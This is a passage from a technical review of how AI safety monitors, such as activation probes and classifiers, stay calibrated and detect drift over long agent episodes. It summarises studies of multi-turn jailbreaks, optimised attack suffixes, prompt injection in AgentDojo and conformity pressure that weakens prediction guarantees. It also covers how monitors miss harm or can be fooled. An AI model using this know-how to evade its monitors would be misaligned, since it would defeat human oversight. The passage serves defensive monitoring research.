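where the developer chooses $\beta$, and a step spent on a label request counts as not covered. With 32 candidates and $\beta=0.95$, a 2,000-step episode would need about 159 labels, and the guaranteed coverage would be only 57%. For 200 steps it would be 14%. The shortfall drops below five percentage points only at around a million steps.

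Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on prompts sorted into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. Their base classifier was trained on plainly worded prompts, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on prompts rewritten to evade detection. With $\beta=0.75$ and 64 candidate thresholds, OCPQ's prediction sets contained the true label for 72.1% of the rewritten prompts, well above the guaranteed 48%, and included about three of the 14 labels on average. Adaptive conformal inference reached the same coverage with somewhat smaller sets, but it used the true label at every step, whereas OCPQ requested labels on about 5% of steps.

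These were streams of thousands of separate prompts. The guarantee also requires the whole stream to be fixed before monitoring begins, though it allows an adversary to have designed the stream. This assumption would often fail in an episode, because asking a person about one action can pause the agent or change what it does next, and a user who notices can adapt.

### The same question with a different score

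Reweighting and whole-episode calibration both depend on knowing which features of a situation affect the score. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, show that a guarantee can fail badly when the context changes but the question stays the same. They had four open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions by returning a set of plausible answers to each. The threshold for including an answer was chosen so that the set contained the correct one 90% of the time when the model answered alone.

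They then showed the models the same questions after an invented conversation in which several other agents all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%, because the correct answer dropped out of the prediction set in 19.8% of cases and entered it in only 3.2%. Coverage rose slightly when the other agents disagreed with one another or all gave the correct answer.

Coverage fell further on some questions than it did on average. Hu and Su combined the four models into one system and looked at questions where its confidence had been just high enough to include the correct answer. Coverage on those questions fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage was still 76%. An attacker who didn't know the answers could still find vulnerable questions by targeting the 10% on which the system was least confident. This could reduce coverage on those questions from 92.2% to 51.9%, while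 overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%.

Weighted conformal prediction can't repair this if the input is the question, because each question is as common after as before, so every density ratio is 1. Counting the other agents' messages as part of the input wouldn't help either, because the attacker writes those messages and can change them, which leaves no fixed distribution from which to calculate a ratio.

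Recalibrating on questions asked under the same pressure restored coverage to 90%, but the average answer set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that acts alone only when one answer remains would then do so on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% under normal conditions. Recalibration also requires the developer to know what form the pressure will take.

With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, 74% for Mistral 7B and 90% for Gemma 2 9B. The rate at which a model changed its answer under pressure predicted its loss of coverage better than its accuracy or confidence did, so a developer can test for this weakness before deployment.

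Hu and Su measured answer probabilities, not activation probe scores. Still, the factuality experiments showed that context can reverse what a probe's score means, and a long episode adds context to each request that was absent when the developer calibrated on short prompts. Calibrating on complete episodes accounts for such context, but only the kinds that occur in the calibration set.

Scores can also move when the text stays the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed the numerical precision of eight language models and their temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, average coverage was 90.2% when calibration and deployment used the same settings and 63.9% when they differed. Temperature doesn't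 affect the activations for a given text, but numerical precision does. A developer who calibrates an activation monitor at one precision and serves the model at another could therefore lose the guarantee before an episode starts.

One tested remedy is to calibrate a threshold for each setting and always use the most cautious one. The guarantee then holds in every setting, even if no one knows which is in use. A monitor could likewise limit false alarms across known kinds of episode by using the highest threshold that any kind requires, but it would then miss more harm in the kinds that require a lower one.

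### What is guaranteed within one episode

The table shows each method applied to an agent run of 200 actions. The adaptive method has a step size of 0.01 and a starting level of 0.05, and OCPQ has 32 candidate thresholds.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What it requires | Over 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-episode threshold | Expected loss in the next episode, averaged over episodes | Exchangeable episodes | Holds in full |
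| Weighted threshold | The same, for a new mix of episodes | Correct density ratios, and unchanged scores for each kind of episode | Holds if the ratios are known in advance |
| Bound without exchangeability | The same, minus a loss of coverage | A limit on that loss | Usually too loose to help |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Average error over a long run | A true label after every action | Error rate within 48 points of the target |
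| OCPQ | Expected coverage over a long run | Labels for about 17% of actions, and a stream fixed in advance | Coverage up to 81 points below $\beta$ |

Only the first two methods give a useful limit for an episode of this length, and both limits are averages over many episodes. They do not apply to a single episode once it starts to look unusual. If a drift alarm sounds at action 150, the 1% any-alarm risk is still correct across all episodes, but the risk in this one could be far higher.

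Without labels, none of these methods can reliably calculate a new threshold for the remaining 50 actions. The developer can plan for this by having a drift alarm pass the rest of the episode to a second monitor or a human reviewer. Conformal risk control can limit how often this happens in safe episodes by calibrating the drift detector's threshold on complete runs.

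## Tests of streaming detectors on language-model data

Passing the rest of an episode to a reviewer helps only if the drift alarm is usually right and comes early enough. Researchers have run many of the methods described so far on language-model data, but usually to detect whether a conversation is turning harmful or an agent's work is going wrong. In that work, they take the score as given and study how best to turn it into an alarm. Fewer researchers have tested for changes in the scores themselves.

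### Detecting harm or failure

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, built a test that stops an agent when it is heading for a wrong answer. After each step (a tool call or one step of reasoning), a second model scores the run so far. E-valuator compares how likely the scores would be in a run that fails and in one that succeeds:

$$M_t=\frac{p_{\text{fail}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_{\text{succeed}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)} .$$

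$M_t$ is a likelihood ratio like the one used in the CUSUM, but it covers the whole sequence of scores, so it allows for dependence between steps. If the developer knew both distributions, $M_t$ would be an e-process on successful runs, and raising an alarm when it reaches $1/\alpha$ would keep the any-alarm risk below $\alpha$. Sadhuka and colleagues have to estimate the ratio, using a separate logistic regression for each step. With these estimates, a variant of the $1/\alpha$ threshold exceeded its false-alarm limit on two of three datasets.

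They therefore set the threshold from the highest $M_t$ in each run of a calibration set of complete, successful runs. Their rule is stricter than the earlier whole-episode rule because it also limits the chance that an unlucky calibration set produces a risk above $\alpha$. A 1% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 299 successful runs, compared with 99 for a limit that holds only on average.

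This test has no change point, since each run counts as successful or failing according to its final answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the researchers allowed false alarms on up to 40% of successful runs. E-valuator caught 78% of failing runs with a false-alarm rate of 31%. A single calibrated threshold on the raw score caught only 36%, but its false-alarm rate was 12%, far below the limit. The scores may have been too coarse for a threshold to get closer to the limit. They came from a language model asked to state a probability, and if many runs share the same lowest score, no threshold can separate them.

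Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) got a better result for the single threshold in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. They calibrated the threshold once with conformal risk control and once with a stricter method like the one above, and compared it with two versions of E-valuator that used the same scores and calibration data.

The thresholds flagged wrong answers about halfway through step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. The E-valuator versions caught more of them, but much later. The thresholds caught nearly all the harmful replies in FineHarm, a collection of single replies scored token by token. In conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies, scored turn by turn, the E-valuator version with a calibrated threshold caught the most, though no method reached 80%. The thresholds raised alarms earlier on both harm datasets. False alarms stayed within their limits,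 except when the uncalibrated E-valuator monitored a weak mathematics model at limits of 5% and 10%.

Part of the thresholds' lead may come from how Schirmer and colleagues measured delay. They averaged it over only the sequences each method caught, so a method that also catches difficult cases late looks slower. The pattern still makes sense, because one wrong step can ruin a solution and sharply lower its score, so accumulating evidence adds little. Pressure on a model, however, builds over several turns, which suits a method that adds up weak signals.

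Detection depended heavily on the quality of the score. When the researchers replaced the external verifier on mathematics problems with the generating model's own token probabilities, the detection rate fell from over 90% to about 50%, at a false-alarm rate of about 30%. They also point out that a single threshold does not account for any change in scores with position, and such change is one way a monitor can lose its calibration in a long episode.

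#### CUSUM over conversation turns

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, used a CUSUM to catch multi-turn jailbreaks before the model gives a harmful reply. At each turn, a small network reads the internal state of Qwen2.5-7B and produces a risk $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The detector adds up the log-odds,

$$G_t=\max\left(0,\;G_{t-1}+\log\frac{r_t}{1-r_t}-\kappa\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is the average log-odds in benign conversations. When $G_t$ is high but below the alarm threshold, another small network simulates eight continuations by an attacker and eight by an ordinary user, each three turns long. A large gap between the two groups also triggers an alarm.

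The main test used conversations of about five turns in which AI systems played the attackers. For each attack, GPT-4o wrote a harmless conversation on the same topic. The change point was the first reply that at least two of three classifiers judged harmful, and SafeDream was not given its location. SafeDream caught 88.7% of attacks, on average 1.11 turns before that reply, and flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations. On two other benchmarks, it flagged 6.6% and 8.0% of harmless conversations and caught attacks an average of 1.20 and 1.06 turns early. WildGuard, which classifies each turn separately, flagged 22.4% of harmless conversations in the main test and raised its alarms half a turn late on average.

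| Version of SafeDream | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Average lead in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| Without simulated continuations | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |

Yan and colleagues conclude from the second row that the CUSUM is essential for suppressing false alarms. But without it, the detector also caught more attacks and raised alarms earlier, as it would with a lower threshold. To show that accumulation helps, they would need to compare the versions with and without it at the same false-alarm rate.

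The detector would need changes for long episodes. It subtracts only the benign average, with no extra allowance, which hardly matters over five turns but would make false alarms likely over 2,000. The harmless conversations were also unusually clean, because the researchers regenerated any in which one of the three classifiers flagged a turn.

#### Token entropy within one prompt

The clearest evidence that accumulation helps comes from the token-level CUSUM by Alshaalan and Rodrigues. They collected 1,012 harmful requests, each followed by attack text optimised by computer to get past the model's safeguards, and 1,012 benign prompts chosen so that average predictability couldn't separate the two groups. They recorded where each attack text began but withheld this from the detector.

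On LLaMA-2-7B, the CUSUM on entropy had an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best detector based on averages within short windows. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The CUSUM had the highest F1 on all six models tested, though on Vicuna-7B it led by only 0.001.

A second comparison changed only the statistic applied to each signal. With entropy as the signal, the CUSUM scored 0.82 and a single-token threshold scored 0.70. When the signal was how unlikely each token was, they scored 0.87 and 0.73. An attack suffix raises the signal over many consecutive tokens, which is the kind of change a CUSUM is designed to detect.

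Every alarm on an attack prompt also fell inside the attack text. However, 20% of the prompts that set off the detector were benign. Together with the F1 score, this implies that it flagged roughly 22% of benign prompts, far too many for a monitor that acts alone. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest using it to decide which prompts to send to a stronger classifier. In a stream of 17,297 mostly benign prompts, this cut calls to Llama Guard by 34% to 42%, depending on the Llama Guard version, with little change in F1.

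#### How far the activations travel

Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, records the activation $v_t$ at each user turn and measures how far it has moved. The total distance is

$$C_t=\sum_{i=2}^{t}\lVert v_i-v_{i-1}\rVert .$$

A classifier combines the activation with this distance and four related numbers, including the size of the latest move. It flags the conversation as soon as its estimated probability of an attack passes 0.5. The idea is that an attacker who builds trust, then changes direction and then escalates makes the activations travel further than an ordinary user does.

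On synthetic conversations, adding the five numbers to the activation raised detection from 76.2% to 93.8%, with 3.5% of benign conversations flagged. Kulkarni then trained on a mix of synthetic conversations, real ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the SafeDialBench benchmark. On 1,797 held-out conversations from the same sources, the best probe detected 89.4% of attacks and flagged 2.4% of benign conversations. Detection was lower on the real conversations, ranging from 47% to 71% across models.

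The probe did not transfer between sources. When trained only on synthetic conversations, it flagged 99.1% of benign LMSYS conversations. It caught none of the attacks in SafeDialBench when that benchmark was left out of its training data.

Alarms came before the first openly harmful turn in only 22% to 26% of the original synthetic attacks. The share rose to between 66% and 83% when the attackers took longer to change direction, with an average lead of 1.2 to 1.6 turns.

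Long episodes are also a problem because the total distance $C_t$ can only grow. A harmless conversation of 500 turns will cover more distance than most short attacks. Kulkarni removed the turn number from the inputs because it let length influence the result, and detection improved by 1.2 percentage points. However, $C_t$ still carries much of the same information as the turn number.

The 99.1% false-positive rate is a real example of an activation probe losing its calibration. Kulkarni compared separate datasets and didn't run a drift detector, but an experimenter could switch data sources in the same way partway through an episode and test whether a detector catches the change.

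### Detecting a change in scores

The largest test of drift detection on safety classifiers is the benchmark by Leong. Each step is one prompt, and each stream starts with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from a different collection. The detector uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200, and it receives no information about when the change occurs.

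The 800 runs covered every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. The changes were paraphrased harmful requests, harmful requests in Singlish (a mixture of English and other languages spoken in Singapore), harmful passages inside long harmless texts, public jailbreak prompts, and harmful requests with optimised attack suffixes.

Each run also had a paired stream of 500 harmless prompts with no change. Leong counted a detection as "control-validated" only if the alarm came after the change and the paired stream raised no alarm. This happened in 694 of the 800 runs, or 86.8%. The mean delay was 39.7 prompts with the shorter window and 45.6 with the longer one.

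The detector eventually alarmed in all 800 runs, so none of the other 106 was a missed change. It alarmed too early in 68 of them and on the paired stream in 45, with seven runs in both groups. Those 45 runs account for the false-alarm rates of 2.0% to 9.5% given earlier. The rates are somewhat uncertain because the harmless streams used for calibration overlapped with the paired ones.

The table gives the mean delay, in prompts, for each classifier and kind of change.

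| Classifier | Paraphrase | Singlish | Long texts | Public jailbreaks | Attack suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

No classifier was fastest on every kind of input. Llama Guard took more than twice as long as DeBERTa to detect paraphrased requests but was quicker on attack suffixes, which Leong had optimised against DeBERTa. The delay measured on one monitor therefore does not reliably predict the delay on another.

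These are strong results for detecting a change in scores, but the benchmark doesn't measure loss of accuracy. In most of the streams, nearly every prompt after the change is harmful, so a working classifier would usually raise an alarm within the first few, well before the drift detector does.

Leong's software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 examples in the long-text condition. The classifiers received only harmless text in those cases, yet the detector raised an alarm about as quickly as in the other conditions. Some of the paraphrased and Singlish examples were refusals from the model that was meant to rewrite the requests. The detector may have responded partly to these changes in style.

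The streams are also sequences of separate prompts scored by text classifiers, so the benchmark doesn't test how an activation probe's scores change as a context grows.

#### Small changes and mixed traffic

The change in the main benchmark was large. In a separate simulation, Leong tested how well three detectors worked when only a small share of the prompts in a long stream were changed.

| Detector | Smallest share caught in at least 80% of streams | Mean delay at that share | Mean delay when 12% changed |
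|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, window of 100 | 20% | 365 steps | 1,421 steps |
| CUSUM, allowance 0.5 | 4% | 931 steps | 88 steps |
| Exponential moving average, weight 0.05 | 4% | 917 steps | 97 steps |

At 12%, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught the change in only 55% of streams, while the CUSUM caught it in all. This agrees with the theory, since a fixed window discards weak evidence that a running sum accumulates. But a delay of about 900 steps is longer than many agent runs. Leong drew the scores from a clipped normal distribution rather than from real prompts, and started every detector at the moment of change. The false-alarm rates also differed, at 8% for the window test, 6% for the CUSUM and 4% for the moving average.

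The evidence about the CUSUM conflicts on more realistic harmless traffic. In the run where the window test's false alarms rose 5.4-fold on the mixed traffic described earlier, the CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100%. In another run of nominally the same experiment, the CUSUM's rate rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong couldn't reconcile the two results and doesn't claim that the CUSUM is robust.

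Real traffic might be even harder, because a deployed monitor would also have to handle the harmless prompts that Leong removed before the test. These were the ones that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, and they included 62% of the creative writing.

A betting test was slower than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at detecting an abrupt change, taking 35.7 steps on average compared with 27.5 when both used the same 500 reference scores. Another version, which runs 50 bets with different starting points, had false-alarm rates of at most 1% without separate tuning for each classifier, but it was less sensitive. When the share of changed prompts rose gradually to 20%, it caught 13% of the Llama Guard streams, compared with 97% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The low false-alarm rates also come from an easy test, because Leong made the harmless streams by resampling the reference scores.

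### Estimating errors without labels

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, come closer to detecting a monitor's failure because they track estimated errors instead of raw scores. They train probes on the internal state of a safety classifier to estimate the probability that its verdict is wrong, using one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones because the two kinds of error look different. A CUSUM then counts how often the estimated chance of a correct verdict is unusually low. The method needs no labels once the probes are in place.

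They tested this on Llama Guard 3, counting each prompt and its reply as one step. After 2,000 ordinary items, they added material from a category of harm missing from the second probe's training data, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The harmful items that the classifier let through made up 10.5% to 40.9% of this material, depending on the category.

The detector, which uses estimated errors, raised an alarm in all 100 runs, when the new material's share had reached a median of 11.5%. By then about 7,300 items had passed since the material first appeared, about 420 of them from the new category. The detector also raised false alarms on 14 of 90 streams without added material. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's ordinary scores also detected all 100 changes, at a slightly higher median share of 13.4%, but raised no false alarms on the same 90 streams.

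An alarm from this detector still doesn't prove that the classifier has got worse at recognising harm. If a monitor always misses 20% of harmful items, doubling the number of harmful items doubles the number it misses, so the estimated errors rise even though the miss rate is unchanged. The second probe can also lose its calibration, and Sandoval and Topcu note that a fall in accuracy could go undetected if it leaves their counts unchanged.

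A follow-up experiment introduced new categories one at a time, repairing the probes after each and then adding that category to the reference sample. In two of the five sequences, the last category never set off an alarm. By then the reference sample contained so much harmful material that the new category didn't change the counts. Nobody labels data unless there is an alarm, so there was no way to tell whether the missed change did damage.

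This detector's timescale suits a service that handles thousands of separate requests, but an agent run of 200 or 2,000 steps would end long before the median alarm.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a test that makes an activation probe lose its calibration at a known point in a single episode and checks whether a drift detector detects the change. Everything needed for the experiment is available, and it would be fairly inexpensive to run.

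A test would start with complete runs of a coding agent built on an open-weight model, some about 200 actions long and others about 2,000. Ding and colleagues collected only 57 sessions, which is too few, so most runs would have to come from agents working on public programming tasks. No project should appear in both the calibration and the test data. The experimenter would train a linear probe for harmful actions, fix its threshold, and save the probe's input activation at each action. With 5,120 numbers per activation at two bytes each, a 2,000-action run would take up about 20 megabytes.

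Saving the activations makes it possible to break the monitor without affecting the agent. For a linear probe with weights $w$, replacing each activation $h_t$ by

$$h_t' = h_t-\frac{c}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

lowers the score by exactly $c$. The agent's behaviour stays the same, because the change applies only to the saved copy. The onset should fall at a random point between 10% and 90% of the way through the run. In half the runs the shift should be abrupt, and in the other half it should build up gradually.

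Five conditions would separate the explanations that a change in scores can have.

| Condition | Safe actions | Harmful actions | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Score as before | Score as before | No drift alarm |
| More harm | Score as before | Score as before but become more common | Monitor alarms, no drift alarm |
| Harmless new kind of work | Score lower | Score as before | No drift alarm |
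| All scores fall | Score lower | Score lower | Drift alarm |
| Only harmful scores fall | Score as before | Score lower | Drift alarm |

Artificial shifts let the experimenter set the exact size and timing of the failure, but real failures may look different. A second set of runs should therefore use natural causes, such as the role-play that reversed factuality probes in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, or a switch to the kind of conversation on which Kulkarni's probe failed. The onset is then when the context changes, and the experimenter has to measure whether the monitor failed at all.

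The snapshot method described earlier can provide that measurement, using known harmful and harmless requests at several positions before and after the onset. The detectors don't see the labels of these requests, except any detectors that take test questions as input.

#### What to compare

The simplest alternative to a drift detector is a threshold that varies with position in the episode, set at the same quantile of safe scores within each range, such as actions 1–100 and 101–500. This corrects for any drift that affects most episodes in the same way. A drift detector is worth having only if it beats this baseline by catching changes that differ from one episode to another.

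The detectors to test are a two-sided CUSUM, a sliding-window test, restarted bets, disagreement with a monitor that reads text, and test questions in copied contexts. Comparing them with methods that use the true label of every action would show how much performance is lost without labels. These methods include risk tracking and a CUSUM, described in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), that compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) proposes an e-process for the same purpose as this CUSUM but warns that it may respond too slowly to a change that follows a long stable period. Both check whether probabilities are correct, so they could also raise an alarm when harm just becomes rarer.

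Every drift detector should have the same probability of raising any alarm during a harmless run. Whole-run calibration on 499 harmless runs can hold this probability to 1% on average. A check on another 1,000 harmless runs should produce about ten false alarms per detector, give or take three. With 200 runs for each kind of failure, the standard error of the detection rate would be at most 3.5 percentage points.

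The experimenter should report false alarms separately for unchanged runs and for runs that introduce a harmless new kind of work. A failed run that ends without a drift alarm should count as a miss and be included in the delay figures, because leaving it out would favour detectors that catch only the easy cases.

To compare drift detectors with the length-dependent threshold, the experimenter can place a harmful request at a random position after the onset and record how often it gets through. With a drift detector, the request gets through if the monitor misses it and either no drift alarm has sounded or the reviewer who took over also misses it. The calculation has to include the reviewer's miss rate because a drift alarm prevents harm only if the reviewer catches what the monitor would have missed.

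The last condition in the table also checks whether the experiment was set up correctly. If the failure lowers the scores of harmful actions only, and a run contains no harmful actions, the safe scores are identical with and without the failure. A detector that uses only those scores should alarm in about 1% of runs. If it alarms much more often, the experimenter has accidentally given it other information about the failure.

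## What false alarms cost over long episodes

Keeping the false-alarm rate to 1% per episode is hard when every step is another chance of an alarm. Even that rate may be too high if real failures are much rarer than one episode in a hundred. A false alarm does almost no harm if it only adds a line to a log, but it can do a lot if it interrupts somebody's work.

### From one step to a whole episode

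If each of the $n$ steps in a safe episode independently has probability $p$ of a false alarm, the episode has no false alarms with probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability of at least one is therefore $1-(1-p)^n$, the same formula used earlier for tokens. With a 5% false-alarm rate per step and ten steps, this is 40.1%.

Steps in an episode usually aren't independent, and then $p$ and $n$ give only a range:

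$$p \;\le\; P(\text{any alarm}) \;\le\; \min(1,\,np).$$

The risk equals $p$ if every episode has either all of the alarms or none, and $np$ if no episode has more than one.

| False-alarm rate per step | Steps | Alarms always coincide | Independent steps | Alarms never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 5% | 22.6% | 25% |
| 5% | 10 | 5% | 40.1% | 50% |
| 5% | 20 | 5% | 64.2% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.1% | 18.1% | 20% |
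| 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.1% | 86.5% | 100% |

To know the false-alarm risk per episode, a developer has to count alarms over whole safe episodes, which is how Schirmer and colleagues define that risk. The per-step rate isn't enough, even when measured on millions of steps, and neither is the average run length. Gao adds that an agent may retry a task several times. If a reviewer has to look at the task whenever any attempt sets off an alarm, the developer should count false alarms per task, across all its attempts.

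### How many safe episodes certify a threshold

Suppose a developer calibrates on $m$ independent safe episodes, as described earlier, and sets the threshold at the highest of their maxima. The true any-alarm risk can exceed a budget $\alpha$ only if none of the $m$ episodes came from the riskiest fraction $\alpha$ of the distribution. This happens with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that probability below $\delta$, the developer needs

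$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)} .$$

| Any-alarm budget | Safe episodes needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimums, and a developer who has only the minimum number of episodes will miss more drift. With 299 episodes, the threshold is the highest maximum score from any episode, and the average false-alarm risk is about 0.33%, well below the permitted 1%. Using the second-highest maximum instead, which lowers the threshold, requires 473 episodes.

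The episodes must be independent and come from the same distribution as those in deployment. Three hundred runs on one software project may provide much less evidence than the formula assumes.

### Good rankings, poor alarms

Gao applied this kind of calibration to activation monitors in four settings. In Models Under Pressure, the monitor detects high-stakes inputs. In the LASR dataset, it predicts whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request. In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads through a tool, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry them out. In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts whether a web-browsing agent will fail its task.

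Gao set thresholds for false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%, with 95% confidence, and applied them unchanged to test data. The "joint" monitors combine activations with features of the visible text.

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Detected at 5% setting | False alarms at 5% setting | Detected at 10% setting | False alarms at 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, joint | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
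| LASR, joint | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, mean activation | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, last-token activation | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, last-token activation | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

Each AgentDojo case consists of ten attempts at the same task under the same attack. The mean-activation monitor ranked individual attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases in which an attack succeeded. Its threshold had to exceed the highest safe score from almost every calibration case, and no successful attack in the test set scored that high.

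At the 10% false-alarm setting, the last-token and joint monitors detected more than half of the cases, but their false-alarm rates were about twice that limit. For the last-token monitor, the calibration data had put the false-alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. If the test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms in 75 cases would have been only 0.17%. The locked threshold therefore did not stay calibrated when the tasks changed. A monitor that used only the visible text also exceeded the limit, with a false-alarm rate of 20.0%, so the use of activations wasn't the cause.

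Gao planned for at least 40 cases with successful attacks but got 38, and therefore labels the AgentDojo test as having insufficient support. Falling two cases short hardly affects the conclusion.

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent safe calibration cases, too few for even a 10% false-alarm budget, so Gao's procedure sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm. The paper treats this as abstention rather than as a false-alarm rate of zero, which would look like a success. The test runs contained 2,237 scored actions, but those don't count as independent cases.

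Gao also recalculated the AgentDojo results for different numbers of attempts. At the 5% setting, the text-only monitor detected 5 of 14 cases with one attempt each, but only 2 of 38 with ten. These counts are small, and the set of cases changes with the number of attempts, but extra attempts raise the threshold needed for a given budget, as extra steps do in a long episode.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows a similar gap in robotics. OpenVLA is a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Blocking part of the image reduced its successes from 57 to 17 in 100 simulated runs. On failed runs, a linear probe distinguished the last 15 steps before failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972.

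Mahato and Ren then set a threshold at the 95th percentile of step scores from runs with an unblocked camera. The probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run, although warnings were active for only 2.63% of steps. Some of these warnings may have been correct, since the robot also fails many runs with a clear view. They set the threshold on these same runs, so the average of 3.32 checks the calibration but doesn't estimate how often the probe would warn on new runs. The AUROC is probably optimistic too, because the test reused the tasks and starting positions from training.

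### When real failures are rare

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors were on safe runs. That share depends on how many unsafe runs the test data contain, and it would be larger in ordinary use, where unsafe runs are probably much rarer.

The effect on drift alarms can be extreme. Suppose a hypothetical service runs a million episodes, and its activation monitor loses calibration in 100 of them. A drift detector catches 80% of these failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other episodes.

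| | Episodes | Drift alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor has failed | 100 | 80 |
| Monitor still works | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is true. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.008%, and certifying that rate with 95% confidence would take about 37,000 independent safe episodes. If the monitor failed in 1% of episodes instead, about 45% of the alarms would be true with the same detector. Nobody has measured how often safety probes fail within an episode, so developers can't yet tell which case is more realistic.

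A failed monitor does damage only if it misses a harmful action. Suppose the monitor fails in 100 of every million episodes, and one episode in 1,000 contains a harmful action. If harm is no more common when the monitor has failed, the two would occur together only once in every ten million episodes. The alarms would be more useful if the same thing caused both the failure and the harm, as when a conversation leads the model into a harmful role.

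A second check can remove many of the false alarms. For example, the earlier test with 20 known harmful requests had a 3% false-alarm rate and an 87% detection rate. Software could run this test after every drift alarm, which would be in only 1% of episodes. If the test's errors were independent of the detector's, about 70 true alarms and 300 false ones would remain, so nearly one in five of the remaining alarms would be true.

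### What to do after a drift alarm

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth having if the response is cheap. Let $\pi$ be the share of episodes in which the monitor fails, $d$ the share of these failures that the drift detector catches, $s$ the average saving from responding to a true alarm, and $k$ the cost of responding to a false one. Responding pays if the false-alarm rate $f$ satisfies

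$$f < \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{d\,s}{k} .$$

In the invented service, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate is worthwhile only if a true alarm prevents at least 125 times as much loss as a false one causes.

| Response | Cost of a false drift alarm | Effect on later harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | Almost nothing | None |
| Raise the monitor's threshold | No extra computing | The monitor misses more of them |
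| Send the rest of the episode to a language-model monitor | Computing for the remaining steps | The second monitor may catch them |
| Restart the context | Lost progress and repeated work | May restore the monitor's accuracy, but nobody has tested this |
| Pause for a person | A delay and the person's time | The person may catch them |

#### Log it, or raise the threshold

Logging alarms can show how often they are right, though it doesn't prevent failures during the episode. In the hypothetical service, reviewing a random sample of 500 of the 10,079 alarms would find about four real failures.

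Showing the signal to the user would take little extra effort. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 246 people use a chatbot, some with a display of traits such as toxicity and sycophancy computed from the model's activations. The display made people moderately better at predicting and judging the chatbot's behaviour. However, the display didn't show whether a safety monitor was reliable, and with a misuse monitor, the user may be the one misusing the model.

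Raising the threshold is easy but can be dangerous. The monitor in the first section has a threshold of 1.645. If all its scores rise by 1, raising the threshold by 1 restores both error rates. If only the safe scores rise by 1, the same correction restores the false-alarm rate but increases missed harm from 9% to 36%. As in the log-file example, unlabelled safe scores aren't enough to tell which has happened. If the scores have fallen, raising the threshold makes the monitor miss even more harm.

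#### Send it to a language-model monitor

A second monitor can be cheap if it checks only the cases where the probe is uncertain. In Google's work on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues give the probe two thresholds. They accept its classification when the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and send all other cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of cases sent to Flash, this cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also beat Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost.

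This comparison measures error as a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. A developer who cares more about misses might prefer to send more cases to the cascade's next stage. The uncertainty ranges also overlap for most settings, so the evidence that the cascade is more accurate is weaker than the evidence that it uses little compute.

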